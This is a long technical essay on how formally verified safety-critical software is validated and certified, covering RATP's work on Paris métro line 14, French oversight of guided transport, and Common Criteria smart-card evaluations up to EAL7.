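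RATP checked the supplier's generator with a separate tool that reconstructed the source data from the finished data for a computer, a step Boulanger and Gallardo call "reverse transfer". If the generator had left out a set of points or moved the end of a block by ten metres, the reconstruction would have differed from the original. Boulanger and Gallardo report that this step alone revealed "a great many errors", but they don't give a number. The data checks also found acceptable track layouts that nobody had planned for. Reverse transfer cannot find a mistake in the source database, however, because if the generator accurately copies a wrong length, the reconstruction will contain the same wrong length.

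RATP therefore also checked the data against safety rules, which it wrote in a language based on set theory. A theorem prover is a poor tool for this because it is suited to general arguments, and checking the data means going through thousands of particular values. CLEARSY's *Data validation in the Railways* reports that RATP's laboratory began work on a general checking tool while line 1 was being automated. In a trial on data from line 13, the tool checked 400 definitions and 125 rules in five minutes. Siemens and the University of Düsseldorf instead used the model checker ProB, which cut validation from about six months to minutes.

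RATP owns a data checker called OVADO, which uses the language of B. Badeau, Lamare and Chappelin (2022), in *Generating and verifying configuration data with OVADO*, describe its use on line 6. One of their rules requires the speed-limit zones to cover all the tracks. If *T* is the set of all points on the track and *Z*₁ to *Z*ₙ are the sets of points in the zones, the rule can be written as

*Z*₁ ∪ *Z*₂ ∪ … ∪ *Z*ₙ = *T*

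On a track 1,000 metres long, zones from 0 to 400 and from 450 to 1,000 break this rule, because no limit applies at 420 metres. The rule would not detect a zone with a limit of 60 km/h where the curve allows only 40. Detecting that error requires another rule, or a comparison with the track itself.

OVADO consists of two tools that use different technologies and read the data through different input programs. Both tools use the same formal rules, so a wrong rule would affect both. Badeau and colleagues had people check the rules independently, then ran a few tests with deliberately wrong data to see whether OVADO would reject it.

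### Qualifying tools, or checking their results

Tool qualification means showing that a tool is reliable enough for the way a project uses it. The railway software standard EN 50128 makes this depend on the damage a faulty tool could do. A class T2 tool checks something, so a fault in it may leave an error undetected but cannot create one. A class T3 tool produces code or data that go into the product, so a fault in it can introduce an error.

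The same program can therefore move from one class to the other. OVADO was a T2 tool as long as it only checked data, and the program that generated the data needed little scrutiny because OVADO checked its output. On line 6 the engineers used OVADO for the first time to generate data as well as check them, which put it in class T3. About 80 per cent of the formal model now served both purposes, so a mistake in that part could produce wrong data and also prevent the check from catching them. To compensate, independent reviewers examined every element of the model using a 13-item form covering matters such as physical units and missing cases. This added about 10 per cent to the cost of developing the model.

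CLEARSY announced in *Formal Methods for Safety Critical Systems* (2024) that version 2024.6 of Atelier B was to be certified as a T2 tool. The certification was to exclude code generation, which makes sense where a project checks the generated code in some other way, as Siemens did with its two translators.

CLEARSY had learned from its platform-door project on line 13 how expensive the other checks can be. Engineers on that project had to type the code into a Siemens industrial controller, and the repeated reviews of the typed code mostly cancelled out the benefit of the proof, according to *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (Lecomte, Deharbe and colleagues, 2020). When a competitor copied the system and sold it for less, CLEARSY decided to develop its own controller, at a cost of several million euros.

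This controller, the CLEARSY Safety Platform, combines B with redundant hardware. It has two ordinary microcontrollers, each with an assumed failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is at least a thousand times too high for SIL 4. Each runs two different binary programs for the same function. CLEARSY's own compiler produces one directly from the B model. For the other, the model is translated into C and compiled with GCC, a widely used compiler. In every cycle, each microcontroller compares the variables of its two programs. The two microcontrollers also compare their variables with each other at least every 50 milliseconds. Any difference puts the board into "panic mode", which keeps its outputs off until someone resets it. An output can switch on only when one microcontroller supplies the power and the other gives the command.

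If the two microcontrollers fail independently, the chance that the second fails within 50 milliseconds of the first is 10⁻⁵ × 0.05/3,600, or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁰. Such double failures would occur only a few times in 10¹⁵ hours. Faults with a common cause, such as a faulty library used in both binaries, are therefore a much greater concern. Once a safety analysis has ruled out shared causes, Lecomte and colleagues consider identical failures less likely than the "disappearance of the atmosphere" and leave them out of the safety case. They base this on the assumption in the railway standards that independent teams using different technologies will not produce exactly the same bug, but offer no measurements to support it.

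None of the tools that turn a B model into the running program has been proved correct, and the newest had no record of past use. Assessors instead certified the product as a whole, which they had done three times by 2020. The safety case, about 120 pages long, comes with conditions for the buyer, including proving the B model of the application completely. All four running copies come from that one model, so comparing them cannot reveal a mistake in it.

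### Assumptions between subsystems

A railway can be unsafe even when every computer meets its specification, because the specifications may not fit together. Engineers look for such gaps with Event-B, a method related to B that models whole systems. An Event-B model consists of events, each with a condition for when it can occur and a description of what it changes. Events can include train movements and radio delays as well as program steps, so the model can contain both the train's actual position and the position a computer has calculated.

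CLEARSY's *Assigning Safe Executed Systems to Meanings* (2022) gives a property of this kind for a device that measures a train's position and speed. If the device reports a position, the calculation behind it is no older than a fixed maximum delay, and the train's actual position and speed at the time of the calculation were within the computed intervals. The software alone cannot guarantee this property, which also depends on the sensors.

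Suppose a trackside computer receives such a report and has to work out how far the train may have gone. In the report, the front of the train is at 1,000 metres at most and its speed is 20 metres per second at most. The maximum delay is half a second. At constant speed, the train could have reached 1,010 metres, but it may have accelerated since the calculation, so the proof needs a limit on acceleration. If acceleration never exceeds 1 metre per second squared, the train can have gone another 12.5 centimetres, and a bound of 1,010.125 metres can be proved. That proof also assumes that the clocks on the train and beside the track agree. A difference of a tenth of a second would add about two metres.

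The team writing the position software had no reason to mention acceleration, since the software's intervals describe a single moment. The trackside team could have proved its program correct against a specification of 1,010 metres. When the proof fails in the system model, engineers can see that something is missing and decide who has to provide it. The limit on acceleration becomes a requirement for the train's manufacturer, who has to confirm it by measuring real trains.

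## Independent validation and permission to run trains

Before line 14 opened, RATP validated the safety software a second time in its own laboratory. Blanc and Ordioni (2019), in *HLL Tutorial by RATP*, trace this laboratory to SACEM at the end of the 1980s. It belongs to the operator's engineering department, has about 25 staff and judges whether the finished software, together with its data, is safe for passengers. RATP's policy was to use methods different from the supplier's. A team that repeats a proof with the same tool may well repeat the original mistakes. The supplier, Matra, had worked down from the specification to the code in B, so RATP's engineers built their own models from the specification and tested the finished computers against them.

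### The second validation of line 14

The engineers first read the specification of each safety function critically and listed the properties the function had to satisfy. For example, only an equipped train in automatic mode, whose position the system knows, may receive a target. They then modelled the function in ASA+, a tool for describing a system as communicating state machines and simulating it. They connected the model to a simulated environment of moving trains and checked whether the properties held. According to Boulanger and Gallardo, the software of a whole computer was too large for one model, so each function had its own.

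The engineers also took their tests from the models. They ran each test on a bench that combined the real line equipment with a simulator of its surroundings. The ASA+ model served as the test oracle, and the engineers compared the bench results with its output for the same inputs, one cycle at a time. A mismatch meant that at least one of the two was wrong, but matching results could still contain the same mistake from the specification, which is why the critical reading came first.

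For example, such a test can catch errors in how Line 14's software works out which parts of the track are occupied. The line divides its track into "virtual blocks", which are shorter than the stretches its track circuits can distinguish. A track circuit detects a train anywhere on its stretch, and the software works out which virtual blocks the train may occupy. Suppose one circuit covers blocks 1, 2 and 3, and an automatic train reports that it is entirely inside block 2. Block 1 looks free, but an unequipped train's driver can pass a stop signal and might have followed into block 1. The track circuit would show no change, because its stretch was already occupied. Only an optical barrier at the entrance would detect the second train. A tester can send that train in at the worst moment and check that the software keeps block 1 marked as occupied.

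By the end, the laboratory had produced 23 models, 30 test books and more than 5,000 tests, which it ran in simulated real time. It had made 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software.

### Reconciling 110 anomalies with no bugs

The supplier said that no bug appeared after the proof was complete, not even in functional tests. This claim and RATP's count can both be true, although they seem to contradict each other.

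One possible reason is that the laboratory worked during development, in parallel with the supplier's own validation. Its total covers "3 versions in 3 different applications", and if Matra had not yet finished proving the early versions, faults in them would not contradict a claim about proved software.

The laboratory also tested more than the proofs covered. Boulanger and Gallardo count 150,000 lines of Ada for application code and data together, whereas 86,000 lines were translated from B. Pelhate (2001), head of RATP's safety-software unit, notes in the slides *B* that the method did not cover real-time behaviour or the basic software that runs the computer. RATP's engineers separately analysed the timing of messages between computers, so they could have found timing faults that no B proof addressed.

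Boulanger and Gallardo do not say what counts as an "anomaly", but the term presumably included any test result that RATP could not accept. They report only that all the safety-critical anomalies were corrected before the latest version was released, so some anomalies were evidently harmless.

Faults in the requirements seem the most likely cause of many of the anomalies, given the 400 criticisms of the specifications. If the specification had required the software to free block 1 as soon as the automatic train reported leaving it, for example, Matra could have proved that its program did this. RATP's test with the second train would still have failed, and the laboratory would have recorded an anomaly. Matra could have truthfully said that its program had no bug and treated the correction as a change to the specification.

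Boulanger and Gallardo do not break the anomalies down by cause, date or severity, so it is unclear whether any were in code that Matra had already proved. Those would be the most worrying, because they would point to a false proof rule, a wrong description of handwritten code or an error in translation. Even if none were, the second validation found problems that the proofs had missed or could not have found. The claim that no bug appeared after proof is therefore a poor guide to how much checking the system needed before it could carry passengers.

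### Why RATP could not insist on B

Competition law kept RATP from repeating the condition it had set for line 14. Only two signalling suppliers used B in the early 2000s, so RATP's later tenders also allowed any method the bidder could show had equivalent power of proof. The other suppliers could also cite the software standard EN 50128, which accepts development based on testing.

According to Bonvoisin, RATP dealt with the rules through the clause on equivalent methods. Blanc and Ordioni report that RATP had to remove the clause. They don't say when or exactly why, but even with the clause, a bidder that had to prove its method equivalent to B was at a disadvantage against two companies that already used B.

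The competition rules limited what RATP could demand of a supplier's development process, but RATP could still prove properties of the finished software. It first procured a proof tool for suppliers to use, and from 2010 its own laboratory applied the same approach to the onboard controller of line 5 and the train control system of line 13.

### PERF: proof after the software is finished

RATP's method is called PERF, for "Proof Executed over a Retro-engineered Formal model". *The PERF Approach for Formal Verification* (Bonvoisin, Benaissa and colleagues, 2016) describes it as non-intrusive because the laboratory works on the software as implemented and the supplier does not have to change it. A translator converts the supplier's source code into HLL, a language in which every variable is a sequence of values, one for each computing cycle. RATP's engineers add the safety properties they want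 to prove and their assumptions about the surroundings. The tools then break all of this down into logical formulas about individual bits and pass them to a solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true.

The solver looks for a starting state that violates the property. It also looks for a state that satisfies the property but is followed by one that doesn't. If neither exists, the property holds in every cycle, by the same induction that B uses.

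Blanc and Ordioni illustrate this with a counter that starts at 0, rises by 1 in each cycle and returns to 0 after reaching 10. It occupies four bits of memory, so it could hold any number from 0 to 15. The property "the counter never exceeds 10" is easy to prove because it is true at the start, a counter at 10 goes back to 0, and a counter below 10 can rise to 10 at most.

A true property can be harder to prove, such as the claim that the same counter is never 12. A counter at 11 would satisfy the claim and then move to 12, so the induction fails, even though the counter can never reach 11. Engineers can first prove that the counter never exceeds 10 and add that result as a lemma. PERF's tools can also use *k*-induction, which assumes the property for several consecutive cycles. With two cycles, the solver needs a state that leads to 11 to build a counterexample. Only 10 could come before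 11, but the counter goes from 10 to 0. The first two values, 0 and 1, are not 12, so the claim is proved.

An attempt can therefore end with a proof, with a counterexample that shows how the software goes wrong, or without a result. Large problems are more likely to end without a result. In a research project with CLEARSY, RATP tried to prove properties of the function that works out where trains are. The track description for one of line 5's five trackside controllers ran to 150,000 lines of HLL, and the tools could stall on complex functions. The engineers replaced the actual layout with general constraints, such as the rule that a set of points belongs to only one track section. They then checked these constraints against the data of lines 1 and 5.

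Bonvoisin reports that every time RATP used PERF, it found unsafe bugs that the earlier validation had missed, and that engineers could fix them before the system went into service. This is the strongest evidence for a second validation, because these suppliers had already finished their own checks. But Bonvoisin does not say how many bugs there were or describe any of them. The software for lines 5 and 13 was developed in SCADE, a graphical notation with automatic code generation but no proof, so the result shows weaknesses in validation by testing and has little bearing on how many faults remain in software built with B.

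According to Bonvoisin, PERF reduced the total validation workload by about 25 per cent when proof replaced validation tests. The first use on a project takes as much work as conventional validation, because engineers have to adapt the tools to the supplier's development method. The savings come with later versions, when engineers can rerun the same proofs. The 25 per cent figure is RATP's own estimate, and it does not show that tests are unnecessary. PERF can only prove properties that somebody has thought of, and it does not check the engineers' assumptions about the surroundings. Its translators also work poorly on handwritten C and Ada, so a supplier's code may need conventional review as well.

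RATP had fewer methods for checking software written in B. When it automated line 1, it commissioned a "second look" at the Siemens software. CLEARSY's *Analysis of the safety critical software of the PARIS CBTC line 1* dates this review to 2009. CLEARSY's engineers reread the B models and the Ada code, verified the added proof rules, validated the tests and replayed the proofs in Atelier B. The review brought in new people, but the replay used the same method and proof tool as Siemens, and CLEARSY develops that tool. A later paper, *B-PERFect*, extends PERF to B by translating the models into HLL so that different tools can examine them. In 2019, Blanc and Ordioni described the translator as still awaiting industrial development.

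### What the railway standards ask for

Two European standards govern most of the evidence for a system like line 14's. One of them, EN 50129, covers the safety case for electronic signalling equipment. The supplier has to define the system, report on how it managed quality and safety, give the technical argument and list any other safety cases on which this one depends. A signalling product's safety case can rely on a separate one for its computer, and the safety case for a particular line can rely on the product's. Assessors therefore do not have to start from nothing each time, but they must check that each new use respects the conditions attached to the earlier approvals.

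EN 50128 covers the software. Nobody can measure a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour in advance, so the standard prescribes techniques for each safety integrity level (SIL). Slides by Boulanger, who later worked for the assessment company CERTIFER, reproduce tables from the final draft of the 2011 edition. For writing the requirements at SIL 4, the draft highly recommends formal methods, modelling, structured methodologies and decision tables, but it requires the supplier to use only one of them. A company can therefore develop SIL 4 software with good models and thorough tests but no formal proof. A program's SIL shows how rigorous its development had to be, but two SIL 4 programs may rest on very different evidence.

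When software mixes several levels, the draft also treats every component as belonging to the highest level unless the supplier provides evidence that the higher-level ones are independent of the rest. This would be a serious obstacle for a neural network that shared a computer with the braking software. Delseny and colleagues report that EN 50128 accepts artificial intelligence for tasks such as predicting faults and supporting maintenance, but only at SIL 0, where no safety function depends on it. The standard does not recommend it at SIL 1 and above.

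EN 50716 replaced EN 50128 in 2023. It combines the rules for signalling software with those for software on board trains, which were previously in EN 50657. Line 14 is older than all three standards, so its original approval cannot have been based on them.

The required independence increases with the safety integrity level. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, people other than the designers and programmers have to test and validate the software, and the project manager must not control the validator's verdict. The assessor has to be independent of the whole project. In Boulanger's extract, the assessor determines whether the software meets its requirements and judges whether it is "fit for its intended purpose". Under the 2003 edition of EN 50129, the assessor could belong to the supplier or the customer if the safety authority agreed, as long as the assessor was independent of the project team and reported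 directly to the authority.

For changes to the main-line railways, a European regulation of 2013 adds a common safety method. An operator has to show that each risk is acceptable in at least one of three ways:

- It follows a recognised code of practice that fits the situation.
- It compares the new system with a similar one already in service and shows that the differences add no risk.
- It analyses the risk explicitly and shows that it is low enough.

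Métros come under national law, but France also requires them to be compared with an existing system. This favours gradual change, because an operator that automates a second line can compare it with the first, while the first automatic line of a new kind has no closely similar system to be compared with.

### Who allowed line 14 to run

In December 1998, eleven weeks after line 14 opened, the government inspector Jacques Villé finished *Diagnostic de l'exercice, par les directions départementales de l'équipement, de leur mission* (Villé, 1998), a report on how the French state supervised métros and tramways. He found that the supervision still rested on a 1942 decree that everyone regarded as obsolete. Prefects, who represent the state in each department or region, were responsible for the supervision, and local offices of the infrastructure ministry advised them. In the Paris region, that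 office was the regional directorate, the DREIF.

Villé had sent these offices a questionnaire in 1998. The DREIF had the most staff for the task, and its list of systems included the Paris métro, which had one automatic line. It replied that for new lines it had difficulty deciding which certificates and expert reports to demand, whether the ones it received were sufficient, and which standards should apply. It strongly requested technical support on railways. The office responsible for Rouen said that it carried out no checks.

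Neither Villé nor RATP's accounts of the project name the official who authorised line 14. Under the arrangements Villé describes, a prefect presumably gave permission on the DREIF's advice, though the ministry may have made the decision instead. For VAL, the small automatic métros in Lille and Toulouse, the ministry itself approved the general design, and the local offices had fewer difficulties with those lines. In the year line 14 opened, the state's technical service in Paris had doubts about its own ability to judge such evidence. RATP's laboratory was probably the most capable examiner of the software outside Matra.

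Villé proposed adding a team of three to the service that supervised ski lifts, which already had 13 engineers, and leaving the detailed examination to independent bodies paid by the applicant. The law moved in this direction. Bonvoisin explains that from 2002 a guided transport system in a French city needed a complete safety demonstration and an assessment by an approved independent body (OQA). The OQA assesses whether the system complies with the regulations, the European standards and the state of the art, and what level of safety it achieves. The ski-lift service is now the STRMTG, the state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport.

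| Task | Line 14 in 1998 | Paris métro today |
|---|---|---|
| Develop and validate the software | Matra Transport International | The supplier |
| Validate it again for the operator | RATP's laboratory | RATP's laboratory |
| Assess it from outside | No general legal requirement | An approved independent body (OQA) |
| Advise the authority | Presumably the DREIF | The STRMTG |
| Authorise operation | Presumably a prefect, under the 1942 decree | The prefect of the Île-de-France region, under a 2017 decree |

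Today the prefect decides in stages, giving an opinion on the project during the design studies and then authorising construction, certain tests and finally passenger service. *Rapport d'activité 2024* (Latouche Bachelard and Noël, 2025) describes the office that gives the technical opinion at each stage for Paris and north-western France. In 2024 the office filled the equivalent of 9.6 of its 11 posts and supervised 111 transport systems, from the RER to tourist railways. A team that small cannot re-examine the software of every project, so the state's decision depends heavily on the OQA and on the evidence from the supplier and the operator.

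Most of the office's projects concern existing systems. In 2024 it dealt with 10 new lines, 9 extensions and 69 substantial modifications. A substantial modification needs a new authorisation, and the office also examines proposals for smaller modifications. The hard part of any reassessment is finding out which of the old evidence still applies. With PERF, engineers can rerun the proofs on the new version, which is why RATP's savings appear after the first commissioning. A retrained neural network would be difficult to reassess because training can alter every weight, so engineers could not confine their checks to the part that changed.

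### Customer, operator and validator

On line 14, RATP was the customer, validator and operator. Its laboratory was independent of Matra, but the laboratory's staff worked for the same organisation as the people who wanted the line to open.

The main argument for the arrangement is that the laboratory wrote 400 criticisms of the specifications, which it would hardly have done if it only wanted to approve the software. RATP also knew how its trains and drivers behaved, and it had accepted delay for safety before. According to Pelhate, the formal respecification and proof of SACEM delayed that system's entry into service by a year.

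However, an operator that sets the requirements and then validates the system can overlook the same danger twice. A separate laboratory within the same organisation may question a specification but still share its assumptions about how a métro works. RATP also had a reason to want B to succeed, because it had paid to turn Atelier B into an industrial product and had relied on it for a prestigious project. Nearly everything known about the laboratory's work, including the results of PERF, comes from people who worked there.

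Accreditation addresses some of these concerns. According to Boulanger, COFRAC, the French accreditation body, accredited the laboratory's validation process in 1999 and extended this to the B method in 2000. Line 14 had already opened in October 1998, so the accreditation could not have provided any assurance at the time. RATP later became an accredited "type C" inspection body under the standard ISO 17020. A type C body may belong to an organisation that designs, supplies or uses the things it inspects, provided that different people are responsible for the inspection. Type A is the category for fully independent third parties. RATP's accreditation therefore confirms that it has procedures for separating these roles, but does not classify the laboratory as independent of RATP.

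Outside assessors also had ties to RATP. CERTIFER was new in 1998, and its founding members included RATP, SNCF and the research institute INRETS. Its rules allowed it to recruit inspectors from all three. Hennebert, a CERTIFER vice-president whom Villé interviewed, was presumably the RATP engineer who had praised the line 14 software as almost perfect. Boulanger moved from RATP's laboratory to CERTIFER. Villé observed that the real specialists were few and came from a fairly small circle of companies. An assessor from outside that circle would have had fewer conflicts of interest, but might not have known enough to find a missing train in a virtual block.

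RATP kept its laboratory after the law made an OQA compulsory, because, as Bonvoisin puts it, the company still wanted to make up its own mind. This arrangement is better than the one in 1998 because the operator's engineers can use their detailed knowledge of the line to look for faults, while an assessor with no stake in the opening date also judges the evidence. The clearest test of the laboratory's independence would be a dispute, such as one in which it advised against opening a line and management wanted to go ahead. Apart from the delay to SACEM, RATP's engineers have described no such case.

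## Taking a product through a Common Criteria evaluation

RATP could examine its supplier's software because it had ordered the system, ran the trains and had its own laboratory. A bank that buys smart cards from several companies can rarely do this, and the companies would not want to show their source code to every customer. Under the Common Criteria, the developer pays a licensed laboratory to examine the product in confidence. A national agency then checks the laboratory's work and issues a public certificate.

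The French company Thales took a chip called AQUARIUS and the software that runs on it through this procedure. The finished card, MultiApp V5.1, can serve as an electronic passport, a log-in key or a lorry driver's tachograph card. It is a Java Card, which runs small programs called applets, written in a reduced form of the Java language. An applet reaches the card as bytecode, a list of simple instructions that a program called the interpreter carries out one at a time.

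### Setting the boundary and the claims

The developer decides which part of a product the laboratory will examine. In February 2026, ANSSI, the French national cybersecurity agency, certified software from Thales' MultiApp V5.1 card at EAL7, the highest of the seven evaluation assurance levels. The laboratory examined only the interpreter at that level (ANSSI, 2026). The evaluation excluded the operating system and the programming interface that applets call (Thales, *MultiApp V5.1 Java Card Virtual Machine*, 2025).

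ANSSI had already certified the chip and, separately, the card's whole Java Card platform at EAL6 with some additions. The laboratory could therefore rely on the chip's certificate instead of examining the circuits again, much as a railway safety case can rely on an earlier one. A narrow evaluation boundary also keeps the proof manageable, but a buyer who sees "EAL7" in a brochure may think it applies to the whole card.

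The Thales document is a 63-page security target, which identifies the product, the threats it faces and the claims the laboratory must check. It links each threat to a countermeasure. For example, one threat is that an applet reads another applet's data, and the corresponding objective is a firewall between applets. The detailed requirements specify which applet may use which object in each operation. The security target also includes assumptions, such as that every applet has passed through a bytecode verifier before being loaded. If a card issuer skips this check, the certificate no longer describes the card in use.

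A developer can write these claims from scratch or adopt a protection profile, a reusable set of security requirements for a type of product, typically written by users of such products. The AQUARIUS chip conforms to a profile for security chips that the German agency BSI certified in 2014. The interpreter conforms to no profile. Its security target borrows threats and requirements from a Java Card profile, but Thales claims no conformity, presumably because the target covers only part of the system in that profile. Thales therefore chose the interpreter's claims itself, without having to meet a minimum set by an outside group, as the chip did.

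Developers take most functional requirements from a catalogue in the standard and fill in the blanks. *Mind the Gap*, a discussion paper by Beckert, Bruns and Grebing from about 2010, gives the example of a full security log. The developer can choose to ignore new events, prevent the actions that would cause them or overwrite the oldest records. With the last option, an intruder could erase the traces of a break-in by causing enough harmless events. The laboratory could still pass the product if its security target described this behaviour and made no conflicting claims.

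### What the levels measure

The security target also lists assurance requirements, which set out what the developer must document and what the laboratory must check. An evaluation assurance level (EAL) is a predefined package of these requirements. *Common Criteria Certification of a Smartcard* (Lomne, 2016), an ANSSI tutorial, gives the official names of the levels. The other columns of the table summarise the main additions in version 3.1 of the standard, which the laboratory used for the Thales card.

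| Level | Official name | Main additions | AVA_VAN grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | A basic description of the interfaces, and tests by the laboratory | 1 |
| EAL2 | Structurally tested | An outline of the design, and the developer's own test results | 2 |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | Fuller tests, and checks on security where the product is developed | 2 |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | A design of each module, and access to the source code | 3 |
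| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | A design in a structured notation, and well-structured code | 4 |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | A formal model of the security policy, and a complete mapping from design to code | 5 |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | A formal functional specification and high-level design, with proofs connecting them | 5 |

A plus sign, as in EAL4+, means that the developer has added at least one requirement from outside the package.

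The levels measure how deeply the laboratory examined the claims, not how much the product claims to protect. In principle, a product that overwrites its log could reach EAL7 if its developer proved that it always overwrites the oldest record. A product at EAL4 might claim far more protection and provide it. Beckert and colleagues observe that people commonly mistake the levels for a measure of security.

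The last column comes closer to measuring strength. It gives the grade for vulnerability analysis (AVA_VAN in the standard), in which the laboratory looks for weaknesses and tries to exploit them. The product has to withstand an attacker with basic means at grades 1 and 2, "enhanced-basic" means at grade 3, "moderate" means at grade 4 and "high" means at grade 5. The laboratory rates each attack by the time, expertise, equipment and knowledge of the product it requires. An attack that takes a specialist months with an expensive laser gets a high rating, while a script that anyone can run gets a low one. For smart cards, laboratories use a rating scale that ANSSI describes as more demanding than the standard's default.

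Developers can raise the AVA_VAN grade without raising the rest of the package. Lomne's example is an EAL4+ product with AVA_VAN.5, which must withstand the same class of attacker as an EAL7 product. The laboratory knows less about how the developer built the EAL4+ product, so it might miss a weakness that deeper evidence would have exposed. The two scales are therefore connected, but a buyer worried about well-equipped attackers learns more from the AVA_VAN grade than from the EAL.

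### From the laboratory to the certificate

The developer sends design documents to the laboratory and the agency, and product samples to the laboratory. The evaluators first read the design and source code and use them to plan their attacks, so they start with knowledge that an outsider might need months to acquire. They also visit the developer's sites, because source code or sample chips stolen there would make an attack much easier. ANSSI's report on the interpreter lists more than a dozen audit reports on Thales sites.

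In *About the world-first smart card certificate with EAL7 formal assurances*, Chetali and Nguyen (2008), of the card maker Gemalto (later part of Thales), distinguish between correctness and robustness. A card is correct if its software does what the specification requires, and the evidence comes from the development process. It is robust if it withstands physical attacks, which the laboratory has to attempt. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs the chip, for example with a pulse of light, so that it skips an instruction or changes a value. In a side-channel attack, the attacker infers a secret key from measurements such as the chip's power consumption. The coded processor on line 14 detected accidental faults, but smart-card designers have to expect someone to aim a fault at the instruction that checks a password.

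The laboratory sets out its findings in an evaluation technical report. CEA-Leti, the laboratory in Grenoble that examined the interpreter, finished its report on 20 January 2026, with a pass verdict on every task. On 16 February, ANSSI signed the certificate, which is valid for five years. The agency warns that certification is neither a recommendation of the product nor a guarantee that it is free of exploitable vulnerabilities. Researchers have found serious flaws in certified products.

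In France, ANSSI licenses the laboratories and checks their reports. According to Lomne, the developer pays the laboratory for its time and, in some countries, also pays the certification body. ANSSI did not charge developers in 2016, because France regarded certification as a public service, even for foreign companies.

The company that wants the certificate pays the laboratory, so a strict laboratory may lose customers to a lenient one. The main safeguard is that the agency, which does not depend on the fee, can reject the laboratory's report and decides which laboratories may operate. As at RATP, someone with an interest in the result pays for the examination, so it matters a great deal whether the next reviewer has the time and expertise to disagree.

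### A memory policy written in B

The standard packages require mathematical proof only from EAL6, where the developer has to provide a formal model of the security policy and prove that the product's specified behaviour never violates it. *Security Policy*, a teaching example for the B method, shows how such a model begins. It describes a smart card with working memory (RAM), public read-only memory and secure read-only memory. A process runs in user mode or supervisor mode and can ask to read, write or execute a memory cell. The card grants or refuses each request.

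The example's main rule is that a process can read secure memory only in supervisor mode. Let *c* be the cell in the latest request, *o* the operation, *m* the current mode and *r* the result. The rule then becomes an invariant:

type(*c*) = SECURE_ROM ∧ *o* = READ ∧ *r* = GRANTED ⇒ *m* = SUPERVISOR

Suppose the specification grants a read when the cell is outside secure memory or the process is in supervisor mode, and refuses it otherwise. The proof obligation is to show that the invariant holds after every such request. If the card granted a read, at least one condition was true. If the cell is also in secure memory, the first condition was false, so the process must be in supervisor mode.

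The model also needs an operation that returns the card from supervisor mode to user mode. An engineer might write it as a single assignment, *m* := USER. But if a supervisor process has just received permission to read a secure cell, the assignment changes the mode and leaves the permission in place. The card is then in user mode with permission to read secure memory, which violates the invariant. Atelier B would generate an obligation that nobody could prove. The engineer can correct the operation by setting *r* to NOT_GRANTED at the same time.

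Tests might easily miss this mistake. With three types of memory, two types of content (data or code), three operations and two modes, there are only 36 possible requests. A tester could try all of them and get the right answer each time, because the fault appears only when the mode changes after the card has granted a request.

A secret can leak even if every access obeys the invariant. A supervisor process may copy it from secure memory into RAM, where a user process can read it. Preventing this requires another property, about where information may travel, and someone has to think of it. The model also leaves out laser attacks. If an attacker uses a laser to flip the bit that stores the mode, the chip may treat a user process as a supervisor, even though the proof is still mathematically valid. The penetration tests have to cover that possibility.

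### How much the developer has to model

DCSSI's *Target of evaluation's security policies formal modelling* (2008), a note from the agency that preceded ANSSI, explains what French evaluators expect from such a proof. The developer writes formal versions of the security objectives and the security functions, then proves that the functions satisfy the objectives. In the memory example, the invariant expresses the objective and the operations describe the functions. The developer must also justify every assumption in the proof and show that the assumptions are consistent with one another. The evaluators rerun the proof with the developer's tools and check any paper proofs. They also search the published literature for known pitfalls of the method, such as ways of introducing a contradiction.

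The developer must then show how the model corresponds to the functional specification, which describes the product's security functions and their interfaces. At EAL6 this can be a structured argument. At EAL7 the specification is at least partly formal, and the developer must prove that the formal part corresponds to the model.

Choosing which policies to model is harder to regulate. Version 3.1 of the standard leaves a blank for the developer to name them and, as DCSSI points out, gives the laboratory no criterion for objecting to the choice. France closed this gap by requiring evaluators to write their own ideal list of properties and compare it with the developer's. Such a list for the memory example might well have included the copying of secrets into RAM.

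If the developer and the laboratory disagree, the certification body decides. It can accept less than the laboratory wanted, and may take the cost of the model into account, if the developer promises to do better in future evaluations. This flexibility probably persuaded companies to attempt formal models they would otherwise have avoided. It also means that two EAL6 certificates may rest on proofs of very different scope, so a buyer has to read the security target to find out what the developer proved.

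Partial models could be useful for AI components, because a policy about access to memory does not depend on what a program computes. An engineer could prove that the process running a neural network never reads the secrets in secure memory, without a formula for the images the network should recognise. The proof would not show that the network's answers were right.

### The gap between the model and the code

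On Météor, refinement and translation connected the abstract model to the Ada program. A Common Criteria model often covers only the policy and the specification. Programmers write the C code by hand, and the evaluators compare it with the design by reading and testing. Beckert and colleagues stress that the standard does not require a formal proof of the code at any level, even EAL7. They cite critics who call this "testing the paperwork", though the laboratory also attacks the finished product. As far as RATP's accounts show, nobody did that to Météor.

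Researchers have tried to use B to narrow the gap. Haddad (2006), using a bank card as an example, describes a tool that takes a table of access rights and generates a B model whose operations check those rights. *A B Formal Framework for Security Developments* adds a definition of when an application conforms to such a model, so that engineers can trace events in the application back to the abstract policy.

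Chip makers already use B in the more limited way. Atelier B (2021) reports that two manufacturers were using its tool for microelectronic components at EAL6+. Their engineers model the functional specification and the security policy in Event-B and prove that the specification respects the policy. CLEARSY's *Common Criteria standard* (2026) confirms that the company builds formal models for EAL6 and EAL6+ evaluations, after which ANSSI issues the certificates. The companies do not publish the size of the models or the effort they took, so this work cannot be compared with line 14 as the railway projects can.

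### Gemalto's proof beside the code

Gemalto published much more about its Java Card evaluation, which ended in 2007. The SIM card as a whole reached only EAL4+, but the company met all the EAL7 requirements on development. Its proofs concerned the Java Card virtual machine, which includes the interpreter and the firewall between applets. When Nguyen announced the result to other researchers, he said that the proofs ensured the safe execution of any applet that had passed bytecode verification.

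Work began in 2002 with the company Trusted Logic and the research institute INRIA. The engineers used Coq, a proof assistant in which people write proofs and the computer checks every step. They wrote more than 117,000 lines of Coq, modelled the virtual machine at five levels of detail, and proved more than 1,600 theorems. The C code had about 20,000 lines. The evaluation took the laboratory, Serma Technologies, a year, including the time to train its evaluator.

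Chetali and Nguyen considered generating the C code from the formal models, as Matra had done with Ada. But smart-card companies often need a certificate for code they already have, and generated code can be too large or slow for a card. They therefore linked the most detailed model to the code through a thorough manual review. They state in their slides that the C code correctly implements the security functions, but the link between the model and the code depends on the reviewers. They also note that the standard doesn't require this correspondence, and they found the informal tasks the most complex.

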